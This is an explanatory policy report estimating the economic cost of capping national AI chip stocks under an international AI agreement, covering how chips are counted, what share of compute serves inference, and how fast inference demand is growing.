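# The economic cost of capping national AI chip stocks as demand for inference grows

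## Limits on chip stocks and limits on chip use

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for AI calculations. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to create AI models and then run those models for customers. The strongest models need very many of these chips, and only a handful of factories can make them, so most proposals for an international agreement on AI work through the hardware. An agreement could limit how many AI chips each country holds, or it could limit only what the chips are used for. A limit on holdings could restrict chatbots, coding tools and other everyday services that run on the same chips, and use of these services is growing fast. A limit on use mostly avoids this economic problem. A few definitions are needed to assess what a limit on holdings would cost, how high it must be to spare everyday use, and whether governments would accept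 it.

### One chip, two jobs

The best-known AI chip of recent years is Nvidia's H100, which is descended from graphics processors (GPUs). Google makes its own design, the TPU. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, and such chips do AI work tens to thousands of times as fast as an ordinary computer's processor. They need the power supply and cooling of a data centre. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they use the computing speed of a whole cluster instead.

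A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model, which is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, the chips run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, slightly adjust the parameters, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce outputs. Input and output text is divided into tokens, each roughly a short word, and the model does a new round of arithmetic for each token it produces.

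Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. By a common rule of thumb, passing one token forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass of about four operations per parameter to work out corrections to the parameters. Inference is therefore roughly the first third of training, and a chip that does one well can usually do the other. Some firms sell chips specialised for inference, such as Groq's and Amazon's Inferentia. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that people could probably repurpose these for training with some effort, and that designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training before anyone could treat them as harmless. So for now a government that counts chips cannot separate commercial chips from dangerous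 ones.

### Three limits on the same country

Take an invented country, Ruritania, that holds one million AI chips.

A stock cap limits how much AI computing hardware a country may hold, whatever it uses the hardware for. If a country with one million chips promised never to hold more than that number, it could still add computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. A real agreement would therefore have to limit total computing speed instead of the number of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures each chip's speed relative to one H100.

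A production cap limits how many AI chips factories may make, and so limits the stock indirectly. Suppose Ruritania's factories may make 200,000 chips a year, no chips cross the border, and each chip lasts five years. The stock settles at 200,000 × 5, which is one million again. If owners keep their chips running for seven years, the same production cap allows a stock of 1.4 million. Trade further weakens the link between a country's production and its stock. Most countries make no AI chips, and according to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. In practice, a production cap would limit the world's stock, while the market or export rules would determine each country's share.

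A use limit restricts what a country may do with its AI chips but not how many it may own. If the limit banned training runs of more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, the country could still buy as many chips as it liked and continue to use them for inference.

A stock cap is a poor substitute for a limit on the size of training runs. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, ten thousand H100s, one percent of Ruritania's stock of one million, would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a little over two days. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would occupy the entire stock for about 23 days. A cap high enough for a country to serve its customers would therefore still allow most of the training that treaty drafts would forbid. The cap can limit the very largest runs and the total amount of experimentation.

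"Compute" in this literature can mean chips, speed or total operations, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses. The cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), for example, is a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold, which makes it a limit on use.

### Why anyone would cap the hardware

The people who propose these agreements fear that AI systems will become capable enough to escape human control, or to give one company or state power over everyone else. They focus on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, which can be copied freely, chips are physical, expensive and slow to produce, and few companies make them.

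One argument against controlling software alone is that hardware keeps accumulating. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, but data centres keep multiplying. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI systems that improve other AI systems could use all of that hardware, and everyone else would have far less time to react. A commenter on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, preferred a version that lets algorithms improve but heavily restricts the supply of chips, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Supporters of hardware caps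 want this extra time.

The other attraction of a stock cap is that it is easier to verify than a limit on use. Inspectors need only a list of chips and a way to confirm it. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues records the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above a small size. To check what chips compute, the same draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remains, the operator must switch the chips off. A company may reasonably object to giving foreign inspectors access to its data and code, but it has much less reason to object to them counting its chips.

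Counting chips is simpler, though, only if inspectors can find them. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, which calls for a full halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators for training clusters, argues that data centres, unlike chip factories, are easy to hide. If so, this favours production caps over stock caps, since a production cap needs inspectors at only a few factories, while a stock cap needs them wherever a chip might be. But a halt to production would not affect the chips that countries already own.

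The cost of tracking chips is separate from the cost of capping how many a country can hold. *Plan A* would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspection, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax and offers a guess that they would add a few percent to the price of a chip. Even if the increase were several times larger, the expense would be modest compared with that of forbidding a country to buy the chips its customers want.

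### What the existing proposals limit

Proposals to cap chip stocks are rarer than the talk of "compute caps" suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the policies and thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the eight set a threshold, and all four forbid training runs above a certain size. Two of those, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), also forbid computing above a certain speed. The other four (Wasil et al., Harack et al., Baker et al., and Scher and Thiergart) deal mainly with verification and leave the thresholds open.

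| Proposal | Forbids training runs above | Forbids computing speed above | Caps chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit | yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | no limit | yes, as an option |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | no |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | no |
| The four on verification | left open | left open | no |

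The speed limits are equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They apply only to chips working together, so a country could fill any number of separate data centres without breaking the limits.

Only two of the eight include production caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes them more fully. Governments would agree on national quotas, license their chipmakers to produce within them, and adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change. One of the paper's models is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs from a projection of legitimate use. A chip quota like this would need a projection of legitimate demand for AI, and making that projection is most of the analyst's job. The draft by Scher and colleagues merely allows its governing council to limit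 annual production, with room for replacement and modest growth.

None of the tables has a row for a cap on the number of chips a country holds. But seven of the eight proposals call for a register of chip locations, and seven call for on-site inspectors, so most plans to limit chip use already include the means to verify a stock cap. A stock cap would remove the need to monitor what the chips compute, but it would still require a search for hidden chips.

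*Plan A*, which is not among the eight, does contain a national cap. According to the passages quoted in *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario, the countries in the deal limit the growth of their computing hardware to fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is five billion H100-equivalents. Permits are still scarce and expensive, because buyers in the scenario want even more chips. Even a cap this large binds if the country would otherwise hold more chips than it allows.

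### When demand meets the cap

If Ruritania froze its stock at today's million chips, it might use 600,000 to serve customers and 400,000 for research and training. If demand for AI services then doubled, providers would need 1.2 million chips for customers alone, 200,000 more than the country has, unless they used chips more efficiently.

Providers could raise prices until demand falls enough. If each 1% increase in price cuts use by 1%, the price has to double to halve use, and the owners of existing chips collect the increase. Providers could instead hold the price and lower quality, using smaller models or fewer reasoning tokens per answer, until each request takes half as much computing. They could also ration access through queues and daily limits, or by turning away foreign customers. Finally, they could move chips from research to customers, but even if they moved all of them, the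 full million chips would cover only two-thirds growth in customer use, leaving a shortfall of 200,000 chips.

Some supporters of a cap want it to slow research, but a stock cap lets whoever holds the chips decide which uses to cut. A government that feared a rival might well protect its training clusters and make customers wait, in which case the cap would hurt commerce while doing little for safety. Under a use limit, Ruritania would instead buy another 600,000 chips.

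The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a chip can never do more than it does today. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must have come from something other than extra hardware. Phones and personal computers might also take over some of the work.

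These points largely determine the order of an analyst's work. The analyst first has to count the existing chips and find out how many serve customers, because a cap at "today's number" has no clear meaning without those figures. The next steps are to project demand and then adjust for more capable chips and for work that moves to people's own devices. The result is the level at which a cap would not restrict commercial use. For any lower cap, the analyst has to estimate the cost of the shortfall, both in lost output and in data centres built for chips that may never arrive. The analyst can then compare that cost with the cost of limiting use, and check the estimate against places that have capped computing capacity and treaties that have frozen other stocks.

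## Counting the stock and the share that serves inference

A cap limits only what it counts, so policymakers have to choose a unit before they count the stock. If they cap the number of chips, computing power can still grow as owners replace old chips with faster ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts Nvidia's H20, a slower model for the Chinese market, as about 0.15 of an H100 in its *AI Chip Sales* table. It counts AMD's MI300X as about 1.3 H100s and Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3. An owner who replaced each H20 with a TPUv7 would have about fifteen times the computing power with the same number of chips.

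Ordinary chip upgrades have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were also faster.

### What each unit leaves free to grow

Counting in H100-equivalents closes that loophole. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (1,979 trillion), then multiplies by the number of chips. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now widely use it for inference, and the major labs also use it for training.

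But H100e is based on the arithmetic speed in a chip's specification sheet, and inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads data from its memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. When few users share the chip, its arithmetic units are idle much of the time because the data arrives too slowly. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory about 20 percent faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). A cap in H100e would count nearly seven H20s as one H100, although for some chatbots each H20 would generate text about as fast as the H100.

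An H100e cap therefore does not limit memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, or the quality of the software. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that inference capacity has lately grown faster than 8-bit computing speed, and better memory and links are the likely reason. This room for inference to grow is an advantage if the cap is meant to spare commerce. A cap on memory bandwidth would instead restrict inference without limiting arithmetic speed, which matters more for training.

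The other candidate is electric power, which inspectors can measure from outside a building, but chips do more work per watt with each generation. Suppose Ruritania, the invented country with a million chips, owns only H100s and replaces them all with GB200s, a later Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100 with its share of the server and other computing equipment at 1,453 watts, and a GB200 at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e. The GB200 has about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the four caps work out as follows.

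| Cap frozen at the level of one million H100s | GB200s the cap allows | Computing speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 2.53 million H100e | 2.09 GW |
| Electric power | 695,000 | 1.76 million H100e | 1.45 GW |
| Memory bandwidth | 419,000 | 1.06 million H100e | 0.88 GW |
| H100e | 395,000 | 1.00 million H100e | 0.83 GW |

A power cap would also need to specify whether it covers the chips alone, all the computing equipment or the whole building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself and about 1,450 watts with its share of the other computing equipment. Cooling and other losses in the building multiply that total by 1.1 to 1.7. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that covers only the computing equipment, as Epoch AI thinks likely, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. If it covers the whole building, OpenAI had just over 1 million,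 about two-fifths fewer, and a treaty with the same ambiguity would leave a similar gap.

### Whose chip is it?

If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, a national cap could count the chips against any of the three countries, depending on whether it goes by location, ownership or use.

National totals differ a good deal depending on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*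 (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the gap between 5 and 10 percent.

Use is harder to track. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most of the leading developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Rental contracts also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that Elon Musk's company xAI had built for itself. If the two companies had been in different countries, a register of chips by user would have had to shift all of that capacity from one national account to the other, even though no chips moved. Foreign rentals are also easy to miss. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates count hardware that physically entered China but omit foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

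Counting chips by where they are located looks like the best basis for a stock cap, because inspectors can check location and a government that abandons the agreement can seize chips on its own soil far more easily than chips abroad. But chips that a country runs for foreign customers then count against its own cap. This could be a large part of the cap's cost to the United States, whose cloud companies serve much of the world.

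### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took around three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which favours the higher number. But Nvidia may book a sale before the data centre's owner receives the chips, which would favour the lower one.

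The stock of AI chips tripled in a single year, so a delay of a few months before chips start running means that a large part of the stock is always waiting to be installed or sitting in unfinished data centers. In most industries, such a delay would hardly affect the total. A treaty that froze "the chips in operation" at the end of 2025 would have left 4 to 8 million H100e in dispute, when the five leading AI labs together used only about 6.1 million.

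The sales figures are uncertain. Epoch AI reconstructs them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its ranges for individual chips run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but old chips are only a small part of a stock growing this fast.

The 2026 total has to be projected from growth rates. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, sales that year were about 13 million H100e. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add 33 million, for a total of about 53 million by the end of the year. Li found 2.6-fold yearly growth in total capacity, which would bring the 20 million to 52 million. Growth was much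 faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

At that pace the world adds nearly 3 million H100e in an average month. If negotiators agreed to freeze the stock at its current level and then took a year to ratify the treaty, whether the cap was based on the stock at signature or at ratification would matter more than almost any other term.

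The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's import data, puts the United States at 78 percent of the computing power that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. The method relies on customs records, which work well here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. If the long-run shares of 72 and 10 percent apply to a stock of 53 million H100e, the United States has about 38 million and China about 5 million.

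China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 percent by computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. If a treaty froze chip numbers and every country later upgraded to the same new chip, China's share of computing power would rise from 10 to 18 percent. China would probably have to import the new chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

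### Does most of it serve inference?

If most AI chips now run finished models for customers, as people often assume, a cap at today's level would hurt commerce almost at once. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five leading labs used at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Split between research and inference |
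|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | about even in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | perhaps 1 million for research |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | mostly research in 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | unknown |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | unknown |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not publish how they split chips between the labs and the rest of the business, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork.

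OpenAI, the best-documented case, had around a billion users, yet only about half of its computing power served them in 2025, up from a smaller share in 2024. At Anthropic, most of the money spent on computing in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. The evidence for DeepMind is indirect. Alphabet's accounts weakly suggest that DeepMind's research used on the order of a million H100e. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40 percent of all Google's computing capacity. On Epoch's figures, that would be 1.4 million H100e, almost everything DeepMind had. The assumption that half of the five labs' computing power served inference is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

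That leaves about 9.9 million H100e outside the five labs. Google says that around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Google's own models. Meta uses roughly half of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of the remainder goes to smaller developers and to companies that run freely downloadable models or build systems for video, biology and robotics. Running a recommender system is inference, even though it produces no text, but the published figures do not separate it from training.

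Even if we know nothing about this remainder, we can set bounds on the share of the world's stock that serves inference. If none of the other 9.9 million H100e did, the share would be about 3 million (half of 6.1 million) out of 16 million, or 19 percent. If all of them did, it would be about 13 million out of 16 million, or 81 percent. If only 12 million H100e are in operation, the bounds are 25 and 75 percent.

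The claim that most AI computing serves inference was unproven at the end of 2025. It holds only if more than half of the chips outside the five labs serve inference, or somewhat more than half if the labs lean towards research. That seems likely, since recommender systems and hosted models have to answer requests all day, but nobody has measured it. The share already used for inference determines how much inference could grow under a cap. If a cap held the stock at 16 million and owners moved every chip to inference, commercial use could grow to about 5 times its current level if inference uses 19 percent of the stock today, but only 1.2 times if it uses 81 percent.

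The share of computing that serves inference probably rose in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion and its computing bill was $6.8 billion. By May 2026 its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year, and its computing bill was on track for about $24 billion a year. If it spent 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, the middle of the range Epoch AI considers, and all of that went to computing, then inference took about 26 percent of the bill in 2025 and 75 percent in the spring of 2026. If the cost of serving customers had meanwhile fallen to 20 cents per dollar, the share would still have risen, to about 38 percent. The revenue and spending figures cover one fast-growing company and come largely from press reports, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry.

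The five big American companies that own 71 percent of the stock have better evidence, because they know which customers rent their chips and how much capacity their own products use. If Google and Meta alone published how the chips outside their AI labs divide between training and inference, the gap between the lower bound of 19 percent and the upper bound of 81 percent would shrink by up to 17 points. The actual reduction would be a little less, because Anthropic rents some of Google's chips and is already counted among the labs. Microsoft could also help. It runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total, perhaps as many as a quarter of that total. These chips all serve inference, so counting them would raise the lower bound from 19 to about 22 percent. A treaty could also require every data centre on its register to report the hours its chips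 spend on each kind of work, and inspectors could check a sample of these reports.

### Inference that is also research

Better data would not settle what counts as inference. Labs now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The attempts are ordinary generated text, so a chip that produces them does the same work as one that answers a customer.

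As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If a lab trains once on everything its model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory. If they were a quarter as efficient, generation would take 57 percent of their time. If reinforcement learning occupied half of the five labs' research chips, counting its text generation as inference would raise the labs' inference share from 50 to 64 percent and the world's by about five points, even though the labs would be serving no more customers.

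Agents that do research inside the labs raise the same difficulty, and their use is growing faster. These agents are finished models, so their work is inference by the usual definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, though OpenAI can see the usage directly.

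The amounts were probably still a small share of total computing spending. A thousand researchers who averaged $2,000 a day would spend $730 million a year, less than 2 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this kind of spending has recently been doubling about every month. Three more doublings would raise the share to nearly 12 percent.

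It makes sense to classify chips by purpose when estimating economic cost. Chips that generate text for a model's own training, or run agents for a lab's researchers, count as research, since customers lose nothing directly if a cap ends those uses. Supporters of a cap would mostly be glad to see both uses shrink. An inspector who sees only the computation cannot apply this rule, because a coding agent does the same arithmetic whether it is improving the next model or fixing a shop's website.

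The split will also change once a limit applies. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

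## Projecting demand for inference

A cap that governments agree on today has to allow for the inference that customers will want in two or three years. That demand depends on how many people use AI, how many tokens each person uses, and how much computing each token takes. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that the first two multiply. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times as much computing.

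The figures companies publish are mostly token totals, which don't measure how much computing each token requires. An analyst who treats tenfold growth in tokens as tenfold growth in demand for chips will probably overestimate demand.

### What the token totals count

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The monthly total grew nearly fiftyfold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) rounds Google's recent growth up generously, to around tenfold a year. It finds the same pace across all providers, using estimates from the technology newsletter Exponential View. Those estimates put the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, which is four times Google's traffic.

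These totals very likely include both the text that users and programs feed into models and the text that models produce. If a typical request has eight input tokens for each output token, only about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second are output.

Google also decides how many tokens some of its products use. When it adds an AI summary to a search page, its company-wide token total rises even if the user wanted only a list of links. O’Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, makes this objection to Google's API figure, which counts the tokens that pass through the interface software developers use. But Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) describes that figure as direct use by customers, so the objection applies better to the company-wide total.

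The API figure is the better guide to what outsiders will pay for, and it has grown more slowly. It rose 4.6-fold, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 22 billion a minute (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), about 30 percent of all the tokens Google was processing that spring.

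These figures count every token equally and don't show the size of the model that produced it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot charges little more than its costs. If so, a GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much computing as a Kimi K2.6 token.

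The chip time needed per token also depends on the length of the input. In Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's recent chips, an output token takes about 40 times as much chip time with an input of 128,000 tokens as with one of 8,000. Much of the increase comes from processing the longer input. Averaged over input and output tokens together, chip time per token rises only about threefold. Token counts that include inputs therefore reflect the effect of long documents better than counts of output tokens alone.

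Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of the growth in tokens therefore comes from customers buying more because prices fell. If a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 1 percent, as in the Ruritania example, halving the price doubles use. So if use grew tenfold while the price halved, it would have grown fivefold at a constant price.

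### If every programmer used AI like the heaviest users

Epoch AI also estimated how much inference the world's software engineers would use if they all worked like the heaviest corporate users. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users.

Epoch AI based its low estimate of use per person on a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The high estimate comes from reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 along with the input tokens. For 14 million people, the total is roughly 14 to 350 trillion output tokens a day, or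 0.2 to 4 billion a second.

The top of this range is hard to believe as a measure of demand. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every working day, the total would be over $1 trillion a year, more than twenty times Anthropic's annual revenue as of May 2026. Apple's $300 is a limit for some staff, and few people spend their whole allowance. The bottom of the range is more plausible. A million output tokens a day costs about $12 at Kimi's prices, or some $60 billion a year for all 14 million engineers.

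In other respects the estimate is too low. It leaves out every other occupation and the engineers who did not yet use AI daily in mid-2025, and Meta's average includes many people who write no code. Estimates of the number of engineers range from 20 to 50 million. The method gives no growth rate and is most useful as a check on how large demand could become if habits at a few companies spread.

### Why agents use so much computing

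The average request in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand, because the agent needs the code it is changing, the instructions and the record of what it has already tried.

An agent also calls the model many times for a single task. Suppose it starts with 25,000 tokens of code and makes 40 calls to fix a bug. Each call produces 1,000 tokens, and running the resulting command adds 2,000 tokens of results. Every call includes everything that came before, so the inputs add up to 3.3 million tokens. With the 40,000 output tokens, fixing the bug takes about 500 times as many tokens as the average OpenRouter request.

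The computing rises less than 500-fold because the provider can store the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. Only about 143,000 of the agent's tokens are new, about 21 times as many as in the average request. A provider that counts the reused text will report nearly 24 times as many tokens for the same work as one that leaves it out.

Reused text still adds work for the chip, which has to read the stored results from memory to write each new token. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that the chip reads about 265 megabytes per output token in a conversation of 8,500 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, this would be about 4 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the stored results to slower memory and bring them back when the agent continues.

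People can also run many agents at once. Someone reading a chatbot's answers can keep up with only one or two conversations, but a programmer can start ten agents and look at the results later. OpenAI's researchers already work this way. Demand can therefore keep growing almost as fast after providers run out of new users. Google's figures are tentative evidence of this. The Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54 percent in the year that API traffic grew 4.6-fold, although the two figures cover different customers.

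### Rationing in 2026, and signs of a surplus

If providers turn customers away, the number of tokens they serve understates demand. In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach these limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding tool, Codex, was surging.

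The limits continued through the summer and autumn. OpenAI removed a five-hour limit on Codex for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints. Rijo reports that, from October 9, free users of the Gemini app could choose only Google's smallest model, though Google gave no reason.

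Limits on flat-rate plans are weak evidence of a chip shortage. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for another request, but ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so the provider would need some limit even if it had idle chips. Tighter limits at peak hours are better evidence, since they suggest that the chips were busy. Anthropic's purchases of short-term computing are also better evidence. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing, which costs more than long-term contracts and which Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was nearly $10 billion.

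By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older Nvidia H200 chips. Those chips provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and the company may prefer newer ones. New American rules that keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may also push more chips onto the American market, which would lower rents even if demand were still growing. As recently as mid-November, Epoch AI wrote that demand exceeded supply.

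A sceptic can also argue that much of today's demand is inflated. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Subscribers use more than they pay for, employees use their company's token allowance, and Google shows AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them. Forss (2026) argues more generally in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

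Google's traffic outside its API was about a sixth of the world's tokens in spring 2026, so five-sixths would remain even if all of that traffic, including every conversation in the Gemini app, were worthless. It is harder to tell how much of the rest people would still use if they had to pay the full cost. The sceptic's case justifies a low scenario, but a few weeks of falling rents are not enough to make that scenario the most likely one.

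### From tokens to chips

Growth in demand for computing equals the growth in tokens multiplied by the change in average computing per token. A provider might serve 100 tokens today, all with a large model, and 1,000 next year, 700 of them with a small model that needs a tenth of the computing per token. Its computing would rise 3.7-fold, from 100 units to 370 (300 for the large model and 70 for the small one). If longer inputs also doubled the large model's computing per token, the total would rise 6.7-fold, to 670 units.

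If customers switched to the small model because they found many new simple jobs, such as sorting email, their demand for computing really is growing more slowly than the token count. If they switched because a new small model can do what only the large one could do before, efficiency has improved. An analyst who subtracts such efficiency gains from demand and also credits them to the chips counts them twice. Demand "at fixed efficiency" therefore means the computing customers would want if chips, software and models stayed as they are today. Past token totals mix the two effects, and only the providers could separate them.

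Chip sales provide a check that doesn't rely on token counts. Measured in computing power, they have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments would rise from 10.1 million chips in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If computing power per chip rises as fast in 2027 as the 2.5-fold growth rate and these shipments imply for 2026, the total computing power sold would grow about 2.2-fold that year.

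Chip sales understate demand when supply is short, because factories can't make enough chips to meet it. Sales also include chips used for research rather than inference. The companies with the most customers have grown faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It also finds that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

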